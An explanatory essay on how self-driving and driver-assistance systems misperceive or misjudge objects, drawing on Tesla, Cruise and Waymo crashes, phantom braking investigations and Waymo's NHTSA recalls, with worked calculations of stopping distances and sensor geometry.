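A vehicle lying on its side is closer to what Alcorn and colleagues tested. In June 2020 a Tesla Model 3 in Taiwan drove into the roof of a box truck that had overturned across a motorway. Traffic cameras filmed the crash in daylight, and the driver reportedly told police that Autopilot was on. The footage doesn't show whether a classifier failed to recognise the truck in this pose or the system ignored it because it was stationary. Driver assistance systems of that period commonly disregarded stationary radar echoes, to avoid braking for bridges and signs, and such a system might also have failed to brake for an upright truck parked in the same place.

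### Vehicles that move in unexpected ways

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving along the shared center turn lane, pulling a pickup truck backwards. The pickup stuck out at an angle into the next lane, where a driverless Waymo car was approaching from behind. The front left of the car touched the pickup. The tow truck did not stop, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed, neither car had passengers, and nobody was hurt.

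According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the rearmost axle of the towed pickup was steered well to one side, so the pickup neither lined up with the tow truck nor followed in its path. (On a vehicle facing backwards, the steering axle is at the rear.) Waymo says its software may incorrectly predict the motion of such a vehicle. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks.

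Waymo does not say what path the software predicted or whether it had labelled the pickup correctly. The software may have wrongly predicted that the pickup would drive off in the direction it was facing, like an ordinary vehicle, or swing back into line behind the tow truck, like a trailer. Either prediction would show the lane as clear a moment later. The label "pickup truck" would be accurate in both cases but would not help, because pickups almost always travel in the direction they point.

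The second contact is more important than the amount of damage would indicate. When a human driver misjudges a strange sight, the error is limited to that driver. All 444 cars covered by the recall had the affected software, so any of them could have made the same mistake with the same pickup.

Nine months earlier, in San Francisco, a car belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of an articulated bus. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed that April, the car at first detected both sections of the bus as the bus pulled out from a stop. As the bus moved into the lane, its rear section hid the front one. The software kept estimating the front section's motion, calculated that it was still moving forward, and assumed that the rear would follow. The bus was slowing down, and the car braked too late.

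The software at Tempe discarded an object's history whenever its label changed, whereas here the software kept old information about something it could no longer observe and relied on it more than on current measurements of the part directly ahead. Software should generally remember hidden objects, since a child who steps behind a parked van is still there, but it is hard to decide how long to rely on an estimate once new evidence contradicts it.

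### A person under the car

On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman in San Francisco was crossing against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 6 metres. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise commissioned a technical review from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Stanford CIS (2024), part of Stanford's law school, notes that the published version is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence of events from that review and from a law firm's report published with it.

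| Seconds from impact | Event | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| −4.8 | The Nissan and the woman are on converging paths | predicted both paths, but did not consider that the two might collide |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | kept the car's speed steady |
| −2.0 | | dropped her track, then regained it only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She enters the car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead | did not brake |
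| −0.3 | | labelled her a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | | commanded braking and steering |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph | registered a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath | |
| 1.83 | | began to pull over |
| 5.8 | A wheel is slipping against her legs | entered a degraded mode and slowed |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good | |

In the last two seconds before the Cruise robotaxi hit the woman, her body was in a position that few pedestrians are ever in, and the software kept losing track of her. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) summarises Exponent as finding that the car accurately detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan that hit her first. That summary is fair for the period before the Nissan hit her, but not for those last two seconds.

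The car eventually braked because something was in the road ahead, regardless of what it was. According to Exponent, braking as soon as the pedestrian entered its lane would have avoided the collision. A car braking at 9 m/s² from 18.4 mph needs 3.8 metres to stop, which leaves only about a third of a second for the brakes to respond. Koopman puts more weight on the earlier seconds, when the software detected a pedestrian standing in a traffic lane and another car heading towards her but did not treat this as a danger.

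The second failure came after the impact. Cruise had designed its cars to respond to a collision by either staying put or pulling out of traffic, depending on what they had hit, where and how hard. The software determined this from its tracking of nearby objects just before contact. By then the woman was so close that the car's body hid much of her from the lidar. The software located her incorrectly and classified a frontal collision as a side impact, for which the response was to pull over. Exponent's review also found that the car was wrong about its own position, which contributed to its moving off (Carrier Management, 2024).

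A wide-angle camera on the car's left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not label or track them. Her body also resisted the car's movement enough to make a wheel spin, which the software treated as a traction problem. That reaction probably spared her worse injuries, since the manoeuvre could have continued for up to 30 metres.

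Legs sticking out from under a car are an extreme case of a familiar object being only partly visible. The car could have stayed still without recognising them, because it had labelled a pedestrian directly ahead 0.3 seconds before hitting something. Koopman argues that this label alone should have kept it stationary until a remote operator had looked, and Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without checking. Cruise's remote staff connected within about five seconds, but the car was already moving by then.

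In its *Equipment Recall Report* (November 2023), Cruise recalled 950 units and wrote that the defect could arise with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground". That description may be too narrow, because Koopman cites evidence that the woman who was hit was at least partly on the bonnet first. Cruise estimated that a collision of this type, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have between 2 and 20 such collisions in 200 million miles, a distance Waymo's fleet has driven.

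California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, one reason the department gave was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging when it met officials the morning after it happened. Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet two days after the suspension, and later dismissed many of its leaders and cut 24% of its workforce. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise's conduct towards regulators probably contributed as much to these outcomes as its software did.

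### Whether these are one failure

Each system relied on an assumption that is nearly always true, such as that vehicles travel the way they face or that the two halves of a bus move together, and each met an exception. Most of these cases probably fit the definition of a corner case as a combination with almost no probability in the training data.

Asking whether a correct label would have prevented each crash helps show engineers what to repair. It would not have prevented the bus crash, because the software had already identified both sections of the bus, and it probably would not have prevented the crash with the towed pickup. At Williston, the system was not built to respond to crossing traffic, whether or not it labeled that traffic correctly. The Taiwan crash is the most likely case of simple misclassification, but it also has the least evidence. In San Francisco, the software labeled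 the woman correctly several seconds before impact but did not anticipate a frontal collision. If it had tracked her steadily until impact, it would probably have registered one.

The pose experiments are the usual explanation for crashes like these, but they directly account for few of them. Training on pictures of buses from every angle would improve a classifier but would not have prevented the bus collision. The companies' repairs were also narrow. Waymo began sending out its update nine days after the Phoenix contacts. Cruise corrected its prediction of articulated vehicles within two days of hitting the bus, but six months later its cars still could not reliably detect a person underneath them.

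## Pictures, reflections and lookalikes

A vision system can recognise a pattern correctly and still be wrong because the thing that normally produces it is not there. A photograph of a stop sign has the same red octagon and white letters as a real one, so a detector that reports a stop sign is doing what it was trained to do. People see the resemblance too, unlike with trick objects such as the printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle. But they have more ways of telling that the real thing is absent.

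### Three thought experiments

A self-driving car might pass a man wearing a T-shirt with a stop sign printed on it, a flatbed truck carrying a row of new traffic lights to a depot, or a bus with a life-size cyclist painted on its side. Most drivers would dismiss the sign, the lights and the cyclist without thinking. A self-driving car could use four kinds of information to do the same.

| | Sign on a shirt | Lights on a truck | Cyclist on a bus |
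|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | shows a small sign on a torso | no help, since the lights are real | shows a flat panel |
| Motion | helps, especially if the man walks | settles it while the truck is moving | shows a rider who never pedals |
| Map | lists no stop sign here | lists no traffic light here | no help |
| General knowledge | people wear pictures | trucks carry equipment | buses carry advertisements |

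*Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) explains that people recover depth from a flat image using cues such as size, texture and motion. The shirt makes the size cue misleading. An American stop sign is usually about 75 cm across. If the print on the shirt is 25 cm across and 10 metres away, it fills as much of the image as a real sign 30 metres away. Lidar would measure the 10 metres, and software could then calculate that the sign is a third of the proper size.

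A car with only one camera can use motion to detect the print. Driving 5 metres closer halves the distance to the print and so doubles its apparent width, while a real sign 30 metres away would appear only a fifth wider. Motion is also the best clue that the traffic lights on the truck are not in use, since working traffic lights stay in one place.

Each of these clues can mislead. Depth misleads when a van's mirror-polished sides reflect a real cyclist. A laser pulse that travels 10 metres to the van and bounces another 5 metres to the cyclist returns as if from 15 metres away, so the lidar places a solid rider behind the van's surface. The reflected rider also pedals, so motion does not expose the reflection. To recognise the reflection, the software would have to work out that the rider appears to be inside the van.

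Depth measured with two cameras can go wrong in another way. The software finds the same point in both images and calculates

distance = f × B ÷ d,

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the cameras and d is how far the point shifts from one image to the other. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a gap of 0.3 metres, a shift of 10 pixels means 30 metres. *DoubleStar* (2021) found that strong light can make such software match two separate patches of glare as if they were one object. If the mismatched patches are 60 pixels apart, the software reports an obstacle 5 metres away in empty air.

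Motion does not always distinguish the truck's traffic lights from real ones. When the truck stops at a junction, its lights are stationary and in a place where real ones belong. Checking a map can also give the wrong answer, because crews at roadworks put up temporary lights on trailers. Drivers must obey these lights even though they are not on any map.

Software that uses general knowledge to discount cyclists on the sides of buses may also discount a real cyclist riding alongside the painted bus at the same speed. Braking for the painted cyclist is a nuisance, but ignoring the real one could kill someone, so a system should need much stronger evidence to dismiss a person than to dismiss a stop sign.

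### On the screen and on the road

Most of the real-world cases come from Tesla owners, whose cars display what the software has detected. An object can appear on that display without the car reacting to it, because the planning software can ignore a detection.

The truck carrying traffic lights is a real case from 2021. Futurism's *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?* describes a video in which a Model 3 on Autopilot follows a truck at more than 80 mph while the car's screen shows an endless trail of traffic lights. The driver later explained that the truck was hauling lights that were switched off. Jalopnik's *Tesla Autopilot Glitch Makes For Something That Looks Like A Pretty Fun* describes the lights as appearing to fly out of the back of the truck and over the car. The software may have treated traffic lights as fixed to the ground, leaving each one behind on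 the road and then detecting a new one on the truck. The only known error is in the display, and the video is not evidence that the lights affected the car's speed.

The moon is a less clear case. On 23 July 2021 a Tesla owner, Jordan Nelson, posted a video of his car's screen repeatedly showing a low, yellowish moon over the road as a yellow traffic light. He wrote that the car "wanted to keep slowing down" (Jalopnik, *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Feature Mistakes Moon For Yellow Traffic Light*, 2021). But the speed on the screen does not appear to change, according to SlashGear's *Tesla Autopilot System Thinks The Moon Is A Yellow Light*. In Automology's *Tesla’s Autopilot Thought the Moon was a Yellow Traffic Light*, Nelson is reported as saying the car did not slow drastically but he felt some hesitation. A slight effect on the car's motion is therefore plausible, but the only evidence is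 his impression.

The moon looks about as wide as a 30 cm traffic-light lens 33 metres away, so a vision system can't tell them apart by size in a single image. It could do so after the car drove another 17 metres, because a real light would double in apparent width and the moon would stay the same.

Two other cases did affect the car's motion. In *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon*, Levin describes a 2020 video in which a Tesla on a 40 mph road began to slow for a roadside Burger King sign, apparently taking it for a stop sign, and then carried on. In April 2021 another owner reported that his car always came to a full stop at the same spot in the middle of a road. His video showed that the cause was a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. A map of real stop signs could have prevented this if the software gave it priority over the camera. Tesla was still testing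 the feature that responds to traffic lights and stop signs, and owners had to switch it on themselves.

*bAdvertisement* (2022) reports that a detector in research software labelled a person pictured in a bus advertisement as a real pedestrian, though its output was not being used to drive a car.

### The painted wall

All these errors involve seeing something that is not there. A picture of an empty road can also hide an obstacle. Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer, tested this in *Can You Fool A Self Driving Car?*, a video he posted on 15 March 2025. He drove a Tesla Model Y at a styrofoam wall painted to look like the road behind it.

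The Tesla, which relied on cameras, drove straight through the wall. It was on Autopilot rather than the newer Full Self-Driving (FSD), according to InsideEVs. A Lexus with lidar made by Luminar passed the same test, Tangermann reported for Futurism.

Tesla's supporters objected within days. The Express Tribune (2025) quotes one who claimed that no driver assistance was on at impact and that Rober meant the video to promote Luminar. Tesla Oracle, a site that openly takes Tesla's side, complained in *Tesla FSD v13 passes the ‘painted wall test’ while FSD v12 fails* (2025) that Rober had not given the car's model year or software version, and suggested that he had switched Autopilot on too late for any Tesla to stop. Rober responded by posting raw footage.

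It is fair to complain that Rober tested Autopilot, the simpler product, under a title about self-driving cars. Whether Autopilot was still on at impact matters less than people have made out. According to NHTSA (2026), automatic emergency braking in 2021–2022 Model Ys stays active whether or not Autopilot is on. If Rober's car worked the same way, a system that recognised the wall could still have braked after Autopilot switched off.

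Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, repeated the test later that month with FSD on. According to *People keep putting fake walls in front of Teslas*, he used a Model Y with Tesla's older computer and a Cybertruck with the newer computer and cameras. The Model Y, running FSD version 12, failed to stop for the wall, but the Cybertruck, running version 13, stopped. The Model Y's failure weakens the complaint that Rober should have used FSD. Carscoops credited the newer software for the difference. That may be right, but the vehicles also had different computers and cameras, so the test cannot show whether the software, the computer or the cameras mattered.

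Comparing successive camera images could explain the Cybertruck's success without lidar. When a car halves its distance to a flat wall, everything painted on the wall doubles in apparent size, including the distant hills. On a real road, the hills would hardly grow. A camera-only system can use this difference if its software detects it early enough for the car to stop.

*PHANTOM* (2025) describes a related illusion, a flat picture on the road surface that looks like a solid object from one viewpoint. The picture looks distorted from elsewhere, so the car's movement should also reveal that this object is flat, though perhaps after the car has already started to brake.

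### Projected images

Ben Nassi, a security researcher at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, and his colleagues tested two versions of the Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630, a camera-based driver assistance product, with flat images that appeared only briefly (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020, *Phantom of the ADAS*). Both makers' systems treated images that appeared for a fraction of a second as real objects. In the best-known result, the researchers made a Tesla on Autopilot stop in the middle of a road by adding a stop sign to a digital billboard advertisement for 125 milliseconds.

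A car travelling at 30 mph covers 1.7 metres in that time. If the billboard is 30 metres away, the sign's image grows by only about 6% before it vanishes, which leaves the software little motion to check. Software could be designed to require that a sign stay visible for longer, but it would then respond later to real signs, including those that a passing truck hides for most of the approach.

The Model X also had radar, but it did not prevent the error. This is less surprising for a stop sign than it would be for a wall, because radar cannot read signs and a small metal plate beside the road gives a weak echo among many others. Designers can therefore hardly require radar to confirm every sign the camera reports.

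*Ghost Attack* (2026), a paper on deceiving face recognition, concludes from this work that sharper sensors are more susceptible to convincing fakes unless the system has a defence. Paul's test gives some reason to doubt this, because only the vehicle with the newer cameras stopped, though one wall is weak evidence either way. A sharper camera may also reveal the seams and brush strokes of a fake.

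These experiments show that products on sale had this weakness. They cannot be used to estimate how often it causes problems, because the researchers chose the images, and the systems they tested are now several generations old.

### Sudden braking

How dangerous it is to brake for something that is not there depends mostly on the gap to the car behind. Suppose the driver behind copies the braking exactly but reacts 1.5 seconds late. The gap between the cars shrinks by

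change in speed × reaction time.

If the first car slows by 20 mph (8.9 metres per second), the gap to the car behind shrinks by about 13 metres. At 70 mph, a driver keeping the usual two-second distance is 63 metres back, while one following half a second behind is less than 16 metres back.

The largest public record on this problem is NHTSA's investigation into 2021–2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. Drivers had complained of phantom braking, in which the cars slowed suddenly on clear roads while using Autopilot, FSD or adaptive cruise control. NHTSA opened the investigation in February 2022 and had 758 reports by that May, according to its letter to Tesla (NHTSA, 2022).

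NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla. By then the investigation covered 695,000 cars. NHTSA had received 1,182 complaints. Adding Tesla's records and removing duplicates brought the total to about 25,900, or roughly one for every 27 cars. The typical complaint described a loss of 10–20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, which ranges from gentle braking to something close to an emergency stop.

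NHTSA identified no collisions and cited "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers". Drivers had usually pressed the accelerator to override the slowdown. NHTSA also wrote that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect.

Many complaints mentioned sunny weather and shadows on the road. The shadows may have been lookalikes, since a dark shadow can resemble an obstacle, but NHTSA did not establish what the software had detected. It found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data was consistent with the company's move from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. If shadows were the cause, radar could have shown that nothing was there.

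Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 to reduce the problem. Reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The updates probably caused part of the fall, but complaints had also risen and fallen with press coverage, so the counts are a poor measure of how often the cars braked.

A crash on San Francisco's Bay Bridge on 24 November 2022 had worse consequences. According to Jalopnik's *Tesla In Full-Self Driving Mode Caused 8 Car Pile-Up On Bay Bridge* (2022), a Tesla Model S moved into the far left lane at about 55 mph, then braked abruptly to about 20 mph. The crash involved eight vehicles and injured nine people, including a two-year-old boy whose head was scraped, The Intercept (2023) reported. By the same arithmetic, slowing by 35 mph shortens the gap to the car behind by about 23 metres, nearly the whole distance between cars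 one second apart at 55 mph. A car that has just changed lanes may have even less room behind it.

The driver told police that FSD was on. Federal data, which CNN reported and the AI Incident Database lists, show only that driver assistance was on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. Nobody has publicly identified an object that the car braked for, so the crash shows the danger of sudden braking but is not a confirmed misrecognition. It also fell outside NHTSA's investigation, which did not cover the Model S.

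NHTSA treats false activations of automatic emergency braking as a separate problem from the Tesla complaints, and they have a worse safety record. When NHTSA expanded its investigation of the Honda CR-V and Accord in 2024, it counted 1,294 complaints of braking for no reason. Emergency braking in both models combines radar with a camera. The complaints and Honda's own data included 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related. According to NHTSA, a second investigation, into the Honda Insight and Passport, had 475 reports by early 2025, with three crashes and eight injuries. Honda argued that some customers did not understand the system's limits. Emergency braking is designed to brake hard, which may explain why these complaints include crashes and the Tesla ones do not.

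Levin argues that it is safer for a Tesla to recognise too many stop signs than too few. That is probably true on a quiet road, where an unnecessary stop delays the car by a few seconds and a missed sign can put it in front of crossing traffic. It is much less certain on a motorway, where there are no stop signs to miss and the next car may be half a second behind.

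## Objects detected but misjudged

Some objects, such as a plastic bag blowing across a motorway, are not worth braking hard for. Driving software therefore has to estimate how solid or dangerous an object is, how long it will stay, and whether the car has to obey it. A car can detect an object, and even label it correctly, but still respond badly because one of these estimates is wrong.

Most of the public evidence on such errors comes from Waymo, which has to describe safety defects to NHTSA. Its first recall, in 2024, concerned the towed pickup in Phoenix. Its sixth came in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*, and it filed two more that November. Waymo writes the filings itself, and they are short. Some do not make clear whether the software failed to recognise something or recognised it and gave it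 too little weight, although the two faults need different repairs.

### Poles, chains and a delivery robot

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole at low speed while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) that the perception system had given the pole a low "damage score". Waymo did not define the term there, but it is presumably an estimate of how much harm hitting the object would do.

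Suppose that planning software works out the cost of driving into an object as

expected cost = probability that the object is there × damage from hitting it,

and that stopping or steering away costs 20 units. A plastic bag that is 99% certain to be there and would do 1 unit of damage costs about 1, so the car drives on. A pole that would do 1,000 units of damage costs 990, so the car avoids it. But if the software gives the pole the bag's damage figure, hitting the pole also costs about 1. A better detector would not help, because raising the certainty from 99% to 100% hardly changes the result. Waymo's real calculation is surely more complicated, but any system that weighs objects by expected damage can fail in this way.

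Waymo listed four conditions for such a crash:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driveable surface.
- The pole had a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer away.

Safe Autonomy's *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024) examines how a low damage score for utility poles could have passed peer review, simulation and road tests. One possible answer is that where the map shows a kerb in front of a pole, the car keeps away from the pole whatever its score, so a wrong score would have had no visible effect on most streets. Safe Autonomy also suspects that the car would have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble. Waymo updated the software and the map for all 672 affected cars within 16 days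 of the crash.

The cause is less clear in Waymo's recall of 1,212 vehicles over collisions with gates and chains. NHTSA had asked Waymo about seven such collisions, and Waymo reported nine more, none of which injured anyone. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes the collisions to how its software detected the object or how it responded to the detection.

A chain across a driveway is hard to detect because it is thin. If a lidar's beams are 0.2° apart vertically, they are about 10 cm apart at 30 metres, so a chain 2 cm thick can hang between them. A gate is easier to detect but harder to judge, because many gates open as a car approaches. Software that recognises a closed gate still has to predict whether it will be open by the time the car arrives.

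Waymo wrote that its new software "significantly reduced the likelihood" of these collisions. The last collision in the filing happened on 11 December 2024, five weeks after Waymo began installing the update and two weeks before it finished. Waymo does not say whether that car had the update.

That same month, a Waymo car collided with a delivery robot. Waymo reportedly said that its software had identified the robot as an inanimate object. If so, the label was accurate, but it also covers objects that can't move themselves, such as dustbins and cardboard boxes. The label is a reason to protect the robot less than a pedestrian, since hitting it hurts nobody directly, but not a reason to expect it to stay still. It is unclear from the statement whether the software mispredicted the robot's movement, gave the collision too little weight, or braked too late. None of Waymo's eight recalls concerns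 the robot.

### Standing water

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio, Texas, during extreme weather. According to Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". NHTSA wrote more bluntly that the software may let a vehicle slow "and then drive into standing water". The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

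The software had detected the water and registered that it might be too deep, but gave that possibility too little weight. A camera shows the surface of the water but not its depth, so 5 cm can look much like 50 cm. Slowing down works badly for a flood, because the sensors get little more information about the depth as the car approaches, and the car can still end up in deep water. It is a sensible compromise for many other doubtful objects, because it gives the sensors more time and makes any collision less severe.

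Waymo's first remedy, on the day of the incident, was to restrict where and when its cars could drive, using weather-related controls and map changes to make them less likely to encounter a flood on a faster road. This did not change how the software judges water, and the company was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall in May. The restrictions were evidently not enough. That month, Waymo also paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

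### School buses

American drivers generally must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's unusually detailed explanation.

Waymo had designed its software to keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including public and school buses. In August 2025 it released an update that changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated the waiting car as blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off to clear the way.

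The software recognised the school bus well enough to yield to it, but two reasonable rules conflicted and it followed the wrong one. The rule against blocking buses had been in place for some time without causing this behaviour, and it became dangerous only when engineers changed the predictions it used. Someone testing the new prediction software by itself might have found it more accurate than the old version.

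Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. The company installed a correction on all 3,067 vehicles in its fleet between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, soon disputed that the correction worked. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November and asked Waymo to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times. In a letter quoted by Government Technology, the district described a car that drove past a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Some of these cars may not have had the correction yet, since Waymo was still installing it for much of that month.

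That excuse does not cover later cases. The NTSB is investigating an incident in January 2026 in which Waymo cars passed a stopped school bus. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether an earlier recall fixed the problem, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said that every car had the correction, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. If both statements are true, they suggest that the 2025 correction was incomplete and that later changes helped. But eight months without a citation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone has to notice and report the car, and schools close for the summer.

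NHTSA will also use the query to look for the causes of the later incidents, which may differ from the one Waymo described. It began its original investigation after a media report of a car that came out of a side street and passed in front of a stopped bus. A car in that position could make a different error, such as failing to detect a stop arm on the far side of the bus.

### Closed freeway lanes

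Road crews close lanes with cones, signs and vehicles, which may not physically block the lane. A car can usually fit between two cones, so software that detects and avoids every cone can still drive into the closed lane unless it treats the row as a boundary.

Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones 13 times in April and May 2026. According to Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars in Phoenix did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. In the other seven incidents, all on 18 May in the San Francisco Bay Area, cars drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo says this happened because the cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone.

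The "and/or" matters because the two failures need different repairs. Better recognition would help if the software did not recognise the zone, but not if it recognised the zone and treated it as the lesser danger, perhaps because staying out meant a sharp manoeuvre in fast traffic. Waymo addressed both with new software that recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one. Waymo also made it easier for its remote staff to help a car that has entered a zone.

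Slowing down for a suspected construction zone is a good response, unlike at a flood, because workers may be on foot in the lane. It also addresses what most frightened one passenger, Elliot Slade, who told CBS News that the car sped up when he and his fiancée rode through a construction zone that May.

Waymo began returning its cars to freeways on 25 June. On 5 November, three of them entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol officers on Interstate 280 who were running a traffic break so that others could clear debris from the road. In a traffic break, patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that several officers used their vehicles to block the car,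 which then stayed behind them.

In a traffic break, a patrol car weaves across the road but leaves most of the lanes open at any moment, so software that treats it as a slow vehicle will find a gap and overtake. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused by his first traffic break in California. He stayed back because he assumed that a police officer swerving with the lights on did not want to be passed. It is unclear whether the Waymo car failed to recognise a police vehicle or recognised one but did not treat its weaving as an order.

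California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV noted that the new incidents followed an earlier restriction and the corrections Waymo had made after May. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the ban covers driverless testing as well as passenger rides, though Waymo said it would continue testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. To get the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

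Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide, and on 19 November it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. By its count, its cars had entered closed lanes 11 times between 1 October and 9 November, without a collision or injury. As of 30 November it had no software fix and was still keeping the cars off freeways, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

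### The hidden officer

Waymo's other recall that day followed a crash on 8 May 2026. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, summarising the filing, reports that officers were directing traffic by hand at a junction and that a Waymo car stopped when one of them signalled it to. Cross-traffic then briefly hid the officer and the junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* gives a shorter, consistent account.

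The software had recognised the officer and the gesture, and the car had stopped. The most likely explanation for what happened next is that the software treated the order to stop as valid only while the officer was in view.

Ordinary tracking is a poor way to remember an officer's order to stop. Somebody walking at 1.4 metres per second could be 7 metres away in any direction after five seconds, so it is reasonable for a tracker to eventually drop a hidden person. But the order still applies wherever the officer has gone, so the car needs a separate record that remains after the track is dropped. This record should contain the order, the lanes it applies to, who gave it and where that person was standing.

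It is harder to say how long the record should last. A 16-metre truck crossing at 5 metres per second hides the officer for about 3.2 seconds. Suppose that officers hold a line of traffic for 40 seconds on average and are equally likely to release it at any moment. The chance that the officer has released the car while hidden is then

1 − e^(−3.2/40) ≈ 8%.

So the probability that the order still stands is about 92%. The true figure would be higher, because the vehicles hiding the officer were cross-traffic, and an officer who is letting cross-traffic through has almost certainly not released the Waymo car.

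A fixed time limit would not solve this. If the record expires after 10 seconds, the car moves off in the middle of a one-minute hold, but with a five-minute limit it may block the junction long after the officer has left. Moving too early can cause a crash, while waiting too long usually causes delay, though it can obstruct an ambulance. When the order is old and the software cannot determine whether it still applies, it is safer to keep waiting and ask a remote operator to look.

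Events should normally cancel the order, and some that look relevant should not:

| What the car registers | Should it cancel the order to stop? |
|---|---|
| The officer waves the car on | Yes |
| A second officer waves traffic on | Yes, if the signal is clearly for the car's lane |
| The place where the officer stood is in full view, and nobody is directing traffic | Probably, after a short wait, and the lights and signs then apply again |
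| Cars in the next lane move off | No, since the officer may have released only that lane |
| The traffic light turns green | No, since the officer overrides the light |
| The junction looks empty | No, since the officer may be keeping it empty |

The third row depends on the software tracking which parts of the scene are visible to it. Failing to detect an officer is strong evidence that the officer has gone if that patch of road is in clear view, but no evidence if a truck is blocking the view. A system that records only "no officer detected" cannot distinguish these cases.

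The same gap may also explain the rest of the crash. The junction looked clear partly because a large obstruction hid the vehicle that the car then hit. A cautious driver who cannot see past an obstruction edges forward, ready to stop, whether or not a police officer is at the junction.

Hogan raises the harder problem of what the car should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer. One answer is to require less evidence of authority for "stop" than for "go", since stopping for an impostor loses some time but following one through a red light may mean hitting somebody. But anyone could then stop a robotaxi by raising a hand, which would be a nuisance for the company and could frighten a passenger at night.

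Waymo began installing its correction in mid-September and finished on 6 November, but the published accounts do not explain how the new software keeps an order in memory.

### Two readings of the recalls

Waymo's recalls could mean that the reporting system works. The company reported no injuries from the poles, gates, school buses, flooding or closed lanes, so NHTSA and the public learned of these faults before they had seriously hurt anyone. Waymo found the school-bus fault through its own monitoring and then corrected it in every car in the fleet. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, which reviews 78 serious crashes, found that when the cars did make mistakes, they were almost always being too cautious.

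On a less favourable reading, each repair covers only the last surprise. What happened after each one is the best available test:

| Problem | First known event | Correction on every car | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and chains | December 2022 | December 2024 | no further recall |
| Poles | May 2024 | June 2024 | no further recall |
| School buses | September 2025 | November 2025 | more violations, under review |
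| Freeway construction | April 2026 | June 2026 | 11 closed-lane incidents |
| Standing water | April 2026 | driving limits only | service paused in two states |
| Officer's signals | May 2026 | November 2026 | too early to tell |
| Closed freeway lanes | October 2026 | none by 30 November | cars kept off freeways |

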